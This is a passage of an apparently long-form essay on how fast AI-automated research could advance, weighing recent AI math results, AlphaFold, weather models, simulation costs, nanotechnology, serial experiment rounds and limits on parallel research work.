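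The slow path also requires that neither people nor AI find a much better learning method before the 2040s. The author thinks they might not, since it took more than 60 years of computing to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But as one reader replied, earlier computers were too weak to make a transformer useful, and that explains much of the delay, rather than the difficulty of inventing it. Researchers in the 2030s would already have enough computing power to test a new method as soon as they thought of it.

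## How far reasoning and simulation can replace experiments

Unlike AI research, most technology depends on measurements of the physical world, so more research effort speeds it up only to the extent that thinking and calculation can replace those measurements. Mathematics needs no such measurements, and its results in 2026 show how fast a field can move when it requires only thinking.

### Mathematics without a laboratory

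*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open math problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 were resolved each year. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of them in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The most famous result of this period was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are spaced, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic in November, working with the company's internal Claude models.

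By this count, more than 34 years of progress took half a year, a speed-up of at least 68 times. At that rate, a decade's worth of problems would be solved in less than eight weeks. Measured against the best earlier year instead of the average, the speed-up is 16 times. Both numbers are probably a little too favourable to AI, because people have usually got stuck on the famous problems that are still open. But ranking problems by mentions at least prevents anyone from inflating the count with easy ones.

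Other counts are harder to interpret. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's list of problems posed by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Some of those had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because someone found or checked the old proof.

The largest single release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems, all by an unreleased model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math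 problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average computing used was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which *On mass-produced math* values very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on about 9% of them. If failures cost as much as successes, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Drugs have a similar success rate, with about one in ten that enter human trials reaching the market, but a failed drug can take years and many millions of dollars. A 90% failure rate is therefore less of an obstacle for a mathematician with a fast AI than for a drug developer.

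Checking is quick too. A computer can verify a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and 42% of the problems came with a complete Lean proof. The others need human readers or more work by AI. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes the company's warning that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues". Counterexamples can be even quicker to check. On a Sunday in July 2026, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem dating from 1939, with a counterexample, and Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning.

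### Can mathematics keep up this pace?

The results came in more than one batch, and some build on others, so they were not all a backlog cleared in one day. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten earlier results, found with about $2,000 worth of computing in total. In October, the model answered the long-open question of whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, using two other new theorems from the same release. A chain of discoveries that might once have taken three research groups many years can now fit into weeks.

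The supply of good problems could still run short. If 32 of the top 100 are solved every six months, the other 68 will last about a year. Tao (2026), one of the world's leading mathematicians, warned in September that people were using up fruitful open problems faster than new ones appeared. Anyone can invent a problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but solving most invented problems teaches nobody anything. He compared the shortage to a country surrounded by sea running out of drinking water. AI might also become good at posing fruitful problems, but solving famous old ones does not show that it can.

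These results also don't show that physical technology can move as fast. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners do constantly. The old method takes time proportional to n log n, and the new one lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that saves roughly one step in three trillion, ignoring any extra overhead.

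Aaronson still expects practical benefits once people understand the ideas, which may take a while. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the conjectures the model proved, and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson notes that AI could also understand and apply the results, which would remove the need to wait for people to understand them.

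### AlphaFold and the structures people had already measured

In biology, computation replaced a large amount of laboratory work on the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. To measure the shape, researchers usually fire X-rays at crystals of the protein or photograph frozen copies with an electron microscope. This can take months or years and often costs about $100,000. In a blind test in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins with a typical error of about the width of an atom. By 2022 the company had published predictions for over 200 million proteins.

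AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from existing data rather than by simulating how proteins fold. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. AlphaFold also compares a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species. When two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so positions that vary together are probably close together. Biologists had collected these sequences over decades, mostly for other purposes.

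Measuring those 170,000 structures again would cost about $17 billion, at $100,000 each. In 1990 the archive held only about 500 structures, so even a much better machine-learning method would have had very little data to learn from. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that AlphaFold did 80 years of experimental work in one year is reasonable for the predictions, but it leaves out the half-century of measurement that came before them. A field without such an archive would have to create one first.

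AlphaFold also left much to be measured by experiment. When DeepMind applied it to human proteins, it made confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape. Proteins also move, and a single predicted shape reveals little about how. In 2023 the structural biologist Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with new X-ray data and found that about 10% of its most confident predictions contained serious errors. A drug designer who needs to know exactly where a molecule will fit would therefore still want a measurement. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but the archive of protein structures doesn't show whether blocking a protein helps a patient.

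### Learning more from old weather

Weather forecasters have also got more out of data they already had. A conventional forecast uses a supercomputer to divide the atmosphere into millions of boxes and calculate how air, heat and water move between them, one short step at a time. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced GraphCast, an AI model trained on 39 years of weather data. GraphCast uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead, then repeats this step until it reaches ten days. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, and it beat Europe's leading conventional model on about 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy. In February 2025 the European forecasting centre began running its own AI model alongside the conventional one.

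Forecasters had used new satellites, faster computers and better physics to gain about one day per decade, making a six-day forecast as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. GraphCast improved on their work without new instruments, so the old records evidently held useful information that conventional models had not captured. Yudkowsky and Soares are right here that a better reasoner could learn more from existing observations.

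The AI models still depend on physics, though. DeepMind trained GraphCast on weather data in which scientists had used a conventional physics-based model to fill the gaps left by weather stations and satellites. Any model also needs measurements of current weather to make a forecast.

In a study published in 2025, the climate scientist Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed every hurricane and typhoon of category 3 or above from the data, then used the model to forecast category 5 storms. It predicted much weaker ones. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model did better, because it could apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Inventors often need to know about things that nobody has observed, such as how an entirely new material behaves. Existing data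 may mislead an AI in such cases, unless it can calculate the answer from the laws of physics.

### Why exact simulation is so expensive

Physicists have known the laws that govern ordinary chemistry since the 1920s. In principle, a chemist can use quantum mechanics to calculate how any molecule or material behaves without running an experiment. But as the physicist Paul Dirac pointed out in 1929, the equations are far too complicated to solve.

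The trouble comes from the electrons, which all repel one another. A full description needs a number for every possible arrangement of the electrons. Suppose a chemist marks ten positions along each of the three directions of space. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions, two have a million possible arrangements, and the ten electrons in a water molecule have 10³⁰. Benzene, with six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, has 42 electrons and therefore 10¹²⁶ arrangements, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

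Chemists have cleverer exact methods than this grid, but the cost of those also generally explodes as molecules grow. So they use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the list of arrangements with the electron density, meaning how much electron there is at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. A more accurate method, coupled cluster theory, keeps more of the detail and costs much more. The table shows the standard forms of both:

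| Method | Cost of doubling the size of the molecule | What 1,000 times the computing power buys |
|---|---|---|
| DFT | 8 times as much | A molecule 10 times as large |
| Coupled cluster | 128 times as much | A molecule 2.7 times as large |
| Exact, on the grid above | The old cost squared | One more electron |

This limits what an AI could gain from faster computers alone. Scaling up from a small molecule to a whole battery by brute force is hopeless, so progress depends on better approximations. AI may well be good at finding them, and nobody has proved that every molecule engineers care about is hard to simulate. But someone also has to check whether a new approximation is accurate, and for large molecules there may be no exact answer to compare it with.

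### Where density functional theory fails

In the 1960s the physicist Walter Kohn and his colleagues proved that a molecule's electron density in principle determines its lowest energy. The proof gives no usable formula for the part of that energy that comes from the way electrons avoid one another. Researchers have invented hundreds of approximate formulas for it, each with its own weaknesses.

The common approximations in density functional theory underestimate how much energy it takes to free an electron in a semiconductor. They can also predict that an insulator conducts electricity, as happened with the parent compounds of some high-temperature superconductors. Standard versions miss much of the weak attraction between nearby molecules that aren't bonded to each other, although chemists can now correct for most of it.

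The speed of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross, so small errors in the barrier cause large errors in the predicted speed. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole makes the predicted speed wrong by a factor of about 5, and an error of three makes it wrong by a factor of about 150. Popular versions of DFT often get the barrier wrong by several kilocalories per mole. Chemists can use them to predict which of two reactions is likely to be faster if the difference is large, but not to predict reliably how long either will take.

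### Machine-learned shortcuts

AI has made simulation much faster. Researchers can train a model on many finished density functional theory (DFT) calculations, then use it to estimate the result for a new arrangement of atoms instead of running DFT each time. In 2025 Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations. Producing it took about six billion processor-hours, or almost 700,000 years on a single core. A model trained on such data can be around 10,000 times faster than DFT.

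A model that learns only from DFT, however, also learns DFT's mistakes. Microsoft tried to reduce those mistakes with Skala, a version of DFT introduced in 2025 and trained on roughly 150,000 energies calculated with much more accurate methods. For the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms, Skala's typical error was about one kilocalorie per mole, the level at which chemists start to trust a calculation as they would a measurement. But the more accurate methods are practical only for small molecules, so there are far fewer reliable training examples for metals, surfaces and large proteins.

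Simulating molecular processes that unfold over time is still slow. Atoms vibrate so fast that a simulation has to advance in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, and each step depends on the result of the one before. Anton 3, a supercomputer designed for this work, can simulate up to about 200 microseconds a day for a small protein in water. At that rate, simulating one second of a test-tube experiment would take about 14 years.

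Scientists can avoid some of this by skipping uninteresting stretches or treating groups of atoms as single units. Both shortcuts require knowing which details to leave out, and a wrong choice may not be obvious from the simulation.

Calculation can also produce ideas much faster than laboratories can use them. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 380,000 crystals that should be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. The rest were candidates, and a chemist who knows that a crystal should be stable may still not know how to make it or whether it is useful. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the predicted crystals and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

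### Molecular nanotechnology as a test case

Yudkowsky imagined that a superintelligence might obtain molecular nanotechnology within about a week, and Cotra expects it or something similar within a year or two of superhuman AI. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the case for molecular nanotechnology almost entirely on paper, so it is a good test of how far calculation can go.

In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed machines that would build stiff, diamond-like parts a few atoms at a time by pressing reactive molecules into place with a precision of about a tenth of a nanometre. He calculated that one device could perform over a million operations a second, and that a complete system could assemble a one-kilogram object in less than three hours.

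A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. One device adding a million atoms a second would take 1.6 trillion years to make it, so the system would need around five million billion devices, which would have to build one another. If each device copied itself once a day, a single device would multiply to that number in 52 days. Most of the uncertainty about timing is therefore about how long it would take to make the first device.

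Critics doubted that anyone could make it. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that the tools would be too thick to handle individual atoms and would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers. He pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins by joining molecules in a set order. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and cannot make diamond. Living cells prove that molecular machines can make more molecular machines, but not that much harder and faster ones are possible.

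*Grey goo is unlikely* examines the proposed advantages of self-replicating machines over living cells one at a time. An ordinary 3D printer melts material and squeezes it through a nozzle, but a microscopic one could not keep the nozzle hot and its surroundings cold, because heat spreads too quickly over short distances. A machine made from rare elements would struggle to find enough of them to copy itself in the wild, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae. These are serious objections to particular designs, but they count for less against a machine in a factory, where people or robots could supply the materials. They also do not rule out designs that nobody has thought of.

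A 2006 review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurate such manufacturing would be, and recommended experiments. Two years later Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle published the most detailed plan so far for building diamond structures with microscopic tools. It had nine tools and 328 reaction steps, all of which they had checked with DFT. Even if each prediction had only a 1% chance of being wrong, about three steps would fail, and someone would have to find and replace them.

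The physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham received a five-year grant in 2008 to try this kind of chemistry. His group managed to flip pairs of atoms on a silicon surface just by pushing on them, but did not build anything out of diamond. titotal (2023) reviewed this history in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* after consulting Moriarty, and thought it unlikely that even an AGI could invent the technology quickly.

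Some readers replied that slow progress by a few small groups is poor evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The objection is fair, since hardly anyone has worked on the problem and few laboratories have the equipment. But for the same reasons, an AI would have very few experimental results to learn from, and somebody would have to prepare suitable surfaces and tools before the first useful experiment.

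In online arguments about the same question, one defender of a fast timescale gave 10,000 of the world's best scientists perhaps a 40% chance of success if they could think for a billion years with a fixed amount of computing and almost no experiments. His opponent, who runs a company that is trying to build such machines, compared this to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, where no amount of thought would help.

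The comparison with fingers is too pessimistic, because we can derive a great deal about carbon atoms from the laws of physics, whereas we can derive nothing about someone's fingers. However, a billion years of thought does not make up for missing computing power if the calculation is too large. The disagreement is about how many of the uncertain steps an AI could settle by calculation with the computing power it has. Nobody can give a well-founded estimate of that number until someone tests a large set of predictions from such calculations in a laboratory.

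A route through biology looks faster. Drexler suggested in 1981 that engineers could begin with designed proteins, and AI systems now design new proteins that laboratories can order and test within weeks. These systems can draw on the same archive of structures as AlphaFold. The early machines would be soft and would probably work only in water. Getting from them to Drexler's diamond factories would still take several steps, each with less existing data to help than the last. The whole route could conceivably take a year or two, but only if most attempts succeed.

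### Which fields can move at the speed of thought

These cases suggest that a field can advance as fast as researchers can reason when answers are easy to check and they either know the relevant laws and have enough computing power for the calculations, or already have ample data that cover the question.

Ideas must be quick and inexpensive to check in either case, because producing them faster is of little use if nobody can tell which are right. Epoch AI has collected open mathematical problems for which a computer program can check any proposed solution. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts such problems with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

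| Question | Is checking cheap? | Are the laws known and the calculations affordable? | Are there ample relevant data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this theorem true? | Yes, with a formal proof | The rules are known, and AI can often find a proof | None needed |
| What shape is this protein? | Partly, against structures already measured | Laws known, but simulation is slow | Yes, for most ordinary proteins |
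| What will the weather be next week? | Yes, against past weather | Yes, up to about two weeks ahead | Yes, except for unprecedented extremes |
| How long will a new kind of battery last? | No | Only in part | Few for new materials |
| Will a new drug help patients? | No | No | Few for new kinds of drug |
| Will this molecular machine work? | No | Laws known, but calculations can be unreliable | Almost none |

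The rule works better for individual questions than for whole fields. A battery company can calculate a new material's voltage fairly accurately before making it, and AI could screen thousands of materials that way in a day. But to find out whether a battery made with one of them still works after ten years in a car, the company has to charge and discharge it repeatedly, and start over with another material if it fails.

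## How long experiments take when each depends on the last

The time the battery company needs depends mostly on how often it has to start over and how long each attempt takes. Engineers usually work in rounds: they design something, build it, test it, and use the results to design the next version. Each round is a serial step, one that cannot begin until an earlier step has finished, so the times add up:

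calendar time = number of rounds × (time to design + time to build + time to test)

This formula does not include the number of researchers, so extra researchers help only if they reduce the number of rounds or make each round shorter.

### Ten rounds of design, building and testing

Suppose an AI needs one day to design a version of a product, and that version then takes four weeks to build and four weeks to test. Each round takes 57 days, so ten rounds in sequence take about 19 months.

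| Change | Length of a round | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 days | 10 | about 19 months |
| Design becomes instant | 56 days | 10 | about 18 months |
| Better designs need fewer rounds | 57 days | 3 | under 6 months |
| Building and testing take one week together | 8 days | 10 | about 11 weeks |
| Fewer and shorter rounds | 8 days | 3 | about 3½ weeks |

If people had needed six months to design each version, the project would have taken about six and a half years. The AI has already made it four times as fast, but designing each version instantly would save only another ten days. Running fewer rounds and shortening each one would together make the project about 100 times as fast as with human designers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do both.

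### What extra researchers can do

A larger team can reduce the number of rounds by running more experiments in each one. Suppose engineers want to know how much load a component can bear, and there are a million possible answers. If they test one component per round, each result halves the range, so they need 20 rounds. If they test nine per round, each under a different load, each round cuts the range to a tenth, so they need six. With 999 components per round they need two rounds, and with 999,999 they need one.

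At 57 days a round, the search takes about three years with one component tested at a time, 11 months with nine, and under four months with 999. The first thousandfold increase in testing makes the search ten times as fast, the second only doubles its speed, and further increases don't make it any faster.

Medical researchers can also learn a lot from a few large rounds. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies how to compare two treatments when doctors treat patients in groups and see the results only after each group. It measures the total benefit patients lose because some get the worse treatment. With 10,000 patients, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its formula gives a loss of about 100 units if doctors learn from every patient before treating the next, compared with about 460 with two groups, 190 with three and 140 with four. If each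 patient took a month to respond, treating them one by one would take more than 800 years, while four groups would take four months. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the result to more than two treatments, and the number of groups needed still hardly grows with the number of patients.

These methods work because the researchers know all the options at the start. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, proved that for some other problems, extra tests in each round hardly help. They considered a search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface with many dimensions, where each test measures the height at a point the searcher chooses. Even with a huge number of tests per round, halving the error can take four times as many rounds, just as it does with one test per round. Their surfaces have several hidden parts, and a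 searcher learns about each part only after getting the earlier ones right.

The proof covers the hardest surfaces, not typical ones, but engineers have a similar problem when one fault hides another. They cannot see how a rocket's second stage behaves in flight until the first stage works, however many people study the failed launches. Balkanski and Singer also describe a more encouraging case, choosing the best small set from many items when each addition helps less than the last. Computer scientists had recently found methods that get close to the best set in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Ignoring constants, a million items would take roughly 20 rounds instead of a million.

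### Three technologies in a row

Whole technologies can also depend on one another. Suppose biologists need a new microscope to develop a way of controlling cells, and need that method to develop a treatment. If each takes ten rounds of 57 days, the microscope arrives after 19 months, the method after 37 and the treatment after 56. With enough laboratories, three or even a hundred unrelated technologies of the same difficulty would all arrive after 19 months.

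A forecaster who only counts breakthroughs could easily confuse the two situations. A hundred unrelated projects produce a burst of results in month 19, none of which builds on another. Dependent breakthroughs can arrive every few months only if each technology gets through all its rounds in that time. In this example, cutting the number of rounds to three would produce a breakthrough every six months, and cutting each round to eight days instead would produce one every 11 weeks.

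Each technology can also speed up work on the next. If each one halved the length of the next one's rounds, the treatment would arrive after 33 months instead of 56. Teams can also overlap their work. If an early version of each technology were good enough for the next team to start after seven rounds, the chain would take 45 months.

Adding researchers mainly broadens what a field can work on at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with the computer scientist John Gustafson's 1988 observation that people with more processors can take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. An AI workforce could similarly work on every disease at once without curing any particular one much faster. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which considers when a huge, rapid programme to build AGI might succeed, argues that money speeds up work less when people have to solve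 problems in a fixed order than when they can try several approaches to the same obstacle at once.

Pursuing many projects at once would be enough if most major discoveries in biology are independent, as Amodei expects. But CRISPR, one of his examples, depended on genome sequencing. In 2005, biologists matched pieces of it to virus genomes that others had already sequenced, and concluded that it was probably a bacterial defence against viruses. Discoveries that seem independent may still have needed the same tool first.

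### How short can a round be?

Amodei estimates that many experiments on cells take days or weeks, those on animals take months or more, and those on people often take years. The table puts these durations beside typical waits in engineering.

| What researchers wait for | Usual time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cells to grow | Days to weeks | Biological |
| Results from animals | Months, or two years for a standard cancer test in rats | Biological, and legal where regulators require the test |
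| An advanced chip | About 120 days | Technical |
| A metal part to bend a billion times, at 20 times a second | About 19 months | Technical |
| A material to age by ten years | Ten years | Physical |
| Evidence that patients live longer | Years, sometimes decades | Biological, with legal delays |

Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day, so a single edited cell needs about a month to become a billion. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes and reach a billion in ten hours, but it lacks much of the machinery that human cells use to finish their proteins. A smaller test with a thousand human cells needs only ten days of growth, but it will probably miss an effect that occurs in one cell in 100,000.

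The two-year cancer test covers most of a rat's life. For mice, regulators accept a six-month test instead, using animals genetically altered to develop tumours sooner. This test provides less information about how lifetime exposure affects a normal animal. Since 2022, international guidelines have also let companies argue that existing evidence makes the rat study unnecessary. When regulators agree, the company avoids a two-year wait without any new technology, so legal requirements were responsible for part of the delay.

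**Chips.** A chip at the 2-nanometre generation typically takes 120 days to make (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). The trade publication EMSNow gives 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips, plus up to six weeks to package and test them. For all chips, the electronics trade association ECIA gives a range from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months. An AI that designs better chips would have to wait this long to test each design, unless it could learn enough from a simulation or a reprogrammable chip. These methods show whether the logic works, but not what goes wrong in manufacturing.

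The limit is technical, and the Japanese manufacturer Rapidus aims to cut manufacturing time to 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders. At 15 days each, ten rounds of manufacturing would take five months instead of more than three years. Urgent wafers go through the same steps as the others, so most of the 35-day difference is probably time spent in queues.

Rapidus plans to save time by processing every silicon wafer separately instead of waiting for a batch. Ishimaru of Rapidus presented simulations in which this method, combined with smaller lots, cut production time by up to 60%. But Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* notes that some machines will process fewer wafers this way, and that the equipment is more complex and expensive. A company would therefore finish each wafer sooner but produce fewer of them, which might be worthwhile for experiments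 but not for mass production.

Rapidus has yet to show that it can meet these targets. After making one working chip, a manufacturer still has to get enough working chips from each wafer. According to Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, this now takes about a year after the design is finished for advanced chips, compared with three to six months for older kinds.

Metal parts can crack after many small loads, and engineers may want to know whether a part will survive a billion of them. At 20 loads a second, that test takes about 19 months. Ultrasonic machines can apply 20,000 loads a second and finish in about 14 hours, but they use small samples and can heat the metal. The shorter test also leaves hardly any time for rust to form, so metal that passes might still fail at sea.

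Engineers usually speed up ageing tests by raising the temperature. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C. At that rate, a material at 65°C ages about 16 times as fast as at 25°C, and ten years of ageing takes seven and a half months. This works only if the same reactions cause the damage at both temperatures. A battery in a hot oven, for instance, will not show the damage that comes from charging it in the cold. Shorter tests have also led engineers to overestimate the strength of several new steels for power stations, which have to last 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. The engineers had to lower their estimates after longer tests.

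AI can sometimes shorten a test by predicting its result from early data. In 2020 Peter Attia and colleagues at Stanford University and elsewhere looked for the best way to fast-charge a battery without wearing it out. Using a model that predicted a battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges, they compared 224 charging methods in 16 days instead of more than 500 days, which made this step about 30 times faster. But the model had learned from similar batteries that earlier researchers had run until they wore out, so a battery with an entirely new chemistry would first need some full-length tests.

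Medical researchers can shorten trials by using surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the outcomes patients care about. These have worked especially well for HIV. An effective drug lowers the amount of virus in the blood within weeks, and this drop predicts whether patients will stay healthy, so researchers no longer have to wait to see who becomes ill or dies.

Relying on other surrogates has been disastrous. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with those heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers later tracked deaths in a large trial, patients on either of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

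A surrogate for ageing could fail in the same way. Amodei thinks researchers would need early measures of ageing, and an AI could look for them in blood samples that hospitals took decades ago from people who have since died. That would show which measurements predict a long life, but researchers would still have to wait to find out whether a drug that improves those measurements makes anyone live longer.

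Larger trials shorten only some of the wait. If researchers need to see 300 deaths to compare two cancer drugs, they will reach that number sooner with twice as many patients. But a side effect that takes five years to appear won't show up within a year, however many patients they enroll.

Some delays come from rules. Amodei argues that regulators should have approved the first Covid vaccines in about two months instead of nine. The two doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine were three weeks apart, so his schedule would have left only about five weeks for recruiting volunteers and waiting for enough of them to catch the virus. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the geneticist Ran Blekhman writes that ethics approval, biosafety approval and agreements to share data or materials often take many months each. Governments and universities could shorten these delays considerably. A project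 that needs new permission for every change faces the delay in every round instead of only once.

### A ceiling on useful parallel work

Most economic models of research, including MacAskill and Moorhouse's main one, leave out steps that must happen one after another, so they set no limit on the pace of progress. With their value of λ, 10,000 times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast, finishing a year's work in less than nine hours.

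In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, a paper from July 2026, Trammell argues that research can't be scaled up the way manufacturing can. A company that doubles everything in its factory can make twice as many robots, but if two research teams do the same work, the second team's blueprint is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people or AIs do them at the same time, and put the results together.

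Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". It includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents, and simulators accurate enough to let engineers test many changes to a factory at once. In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that parallelization technology can put to use. If a field can use at most 10,000 researchers at once and AI supplies a million, the other 990,000 contribute nothing until that limit rises. If better tools double the limit each year, useful effort also doubles each year, however many chips the AI companies buy.

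Once AI automates research, Trammell sees three possible outcomes:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models still hold.
- If the ceiling rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the level of technology, progress still explodes, but later.
- If the ceiling rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

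Even without an explosion, automation could bring a decade of progress every year if it raised the pace tenfold and kept it there. The third outcome rules out a further climb to a hundred and then a thousand times the old pace.

Nobody knows which outcome to expect. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held back technology more than the difficulty of organising them did. The past is weak evidence about a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years.

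Forecasts can be very sensitive to limits on parallel work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises the standard model for implying that enough first-year students could do better AI research than a leading expert, but keeps its assumption that parallel work has no ceiling. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips occurs in 49% of the paper's simulations. One requirement for an explosion is that the returns from making AI more efficient exceed 1, and the central estimate is 1.07. If limits on parallel work weakened the effect of extra research effort by 7%, that estimate would fall below 1.

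### Could AI copies work together better than people?

Large groups of people are hard to organise. Brooks's law, named after the software engineer Fred Brooks, holds that the effort spent on communication grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand people form almost 500,000.

Copies of an AI could avoid much of this difficulty. Trammell points out that they can start with the same knowledge, share code and experimental records directly, and begin work without years of training. They would also have no wish to leave and start a rival company. He accepts that switching from people to AI could raise the ceiling a great deal, but he expects this to happen only once, with further increases again depending on better tools.

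Copies of an AI also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AIs more varied, perhaps more so than any human team.

Tests in 2026 gave mixed results on whether AI agents benefit from running experiments in parallel. In *ResearchGym* (2026), published in February, agents that could run several experiments at once did worse than agents that ran them in sequence, because they spent their time fixing coordination problems. A month later, *AIRA_2* (2026) reported that its agents completed more experiments in proportion to the number of processors, once they no longer had to wait for each experiment to finish. The February failures were therefore probably due more to poor tools than to a lasting limit. *The second half of harness design*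 (2026) cautions that such short tests cannot show how teams of AIs would perform after months of working together.

Completing more experiments also does not necessarily finish a project sooner. In *AutoScientists* (2026), two processors made each experiment 1.52 times as fast, and four made it 2.18 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, this suggests that extra processors could shorten only about 70% of the work, so even an unlimited number would make each experiment little more than three times as fast. The rest was time the AI spent reasoning, which a faster model could reduce.

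Experiments also have a minimum length. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes two systems. In one of them, AI agents ran more than 60 rounds of machine-learning research, each lasting 9 to 19 hours. Sixty such rounds take three to seven weeks if run one after another. If each round were a standard two-year rat study, the sequence would take 120 years, even if the AIs coordinated perfectly.

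## What automated laboratories have achieved so far

AI has so far sped up scientists' desk work more than their laboratory work. The broadest evidence comes from *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. It covers about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, 2,690 specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. On average, the researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

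### A growing backlog of ideas

Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means doing the same work in 33, or about 1.2 times as fast. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu's figure that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced.

*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that about 44% of the researchers said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering, so the later stage isn't always the laboratory.

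People are often wrong about how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The Google study also recruited its scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A growing backlog shows only that ideas are arriving faster than researchers can test them. Testing may have sped up too, and the extra ideas may not be good. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not measure the ideas' quality, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the researchers said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which could produce more results without more breakthroughs.

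Records of what scientists do with AI avoid the problem of faulty estimates. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. This is consistent with AI speeding up desk work, but chat records reveal little about laboratory work. Laboratories where AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out provide more direct evidence.

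### From proposal to measurement and back

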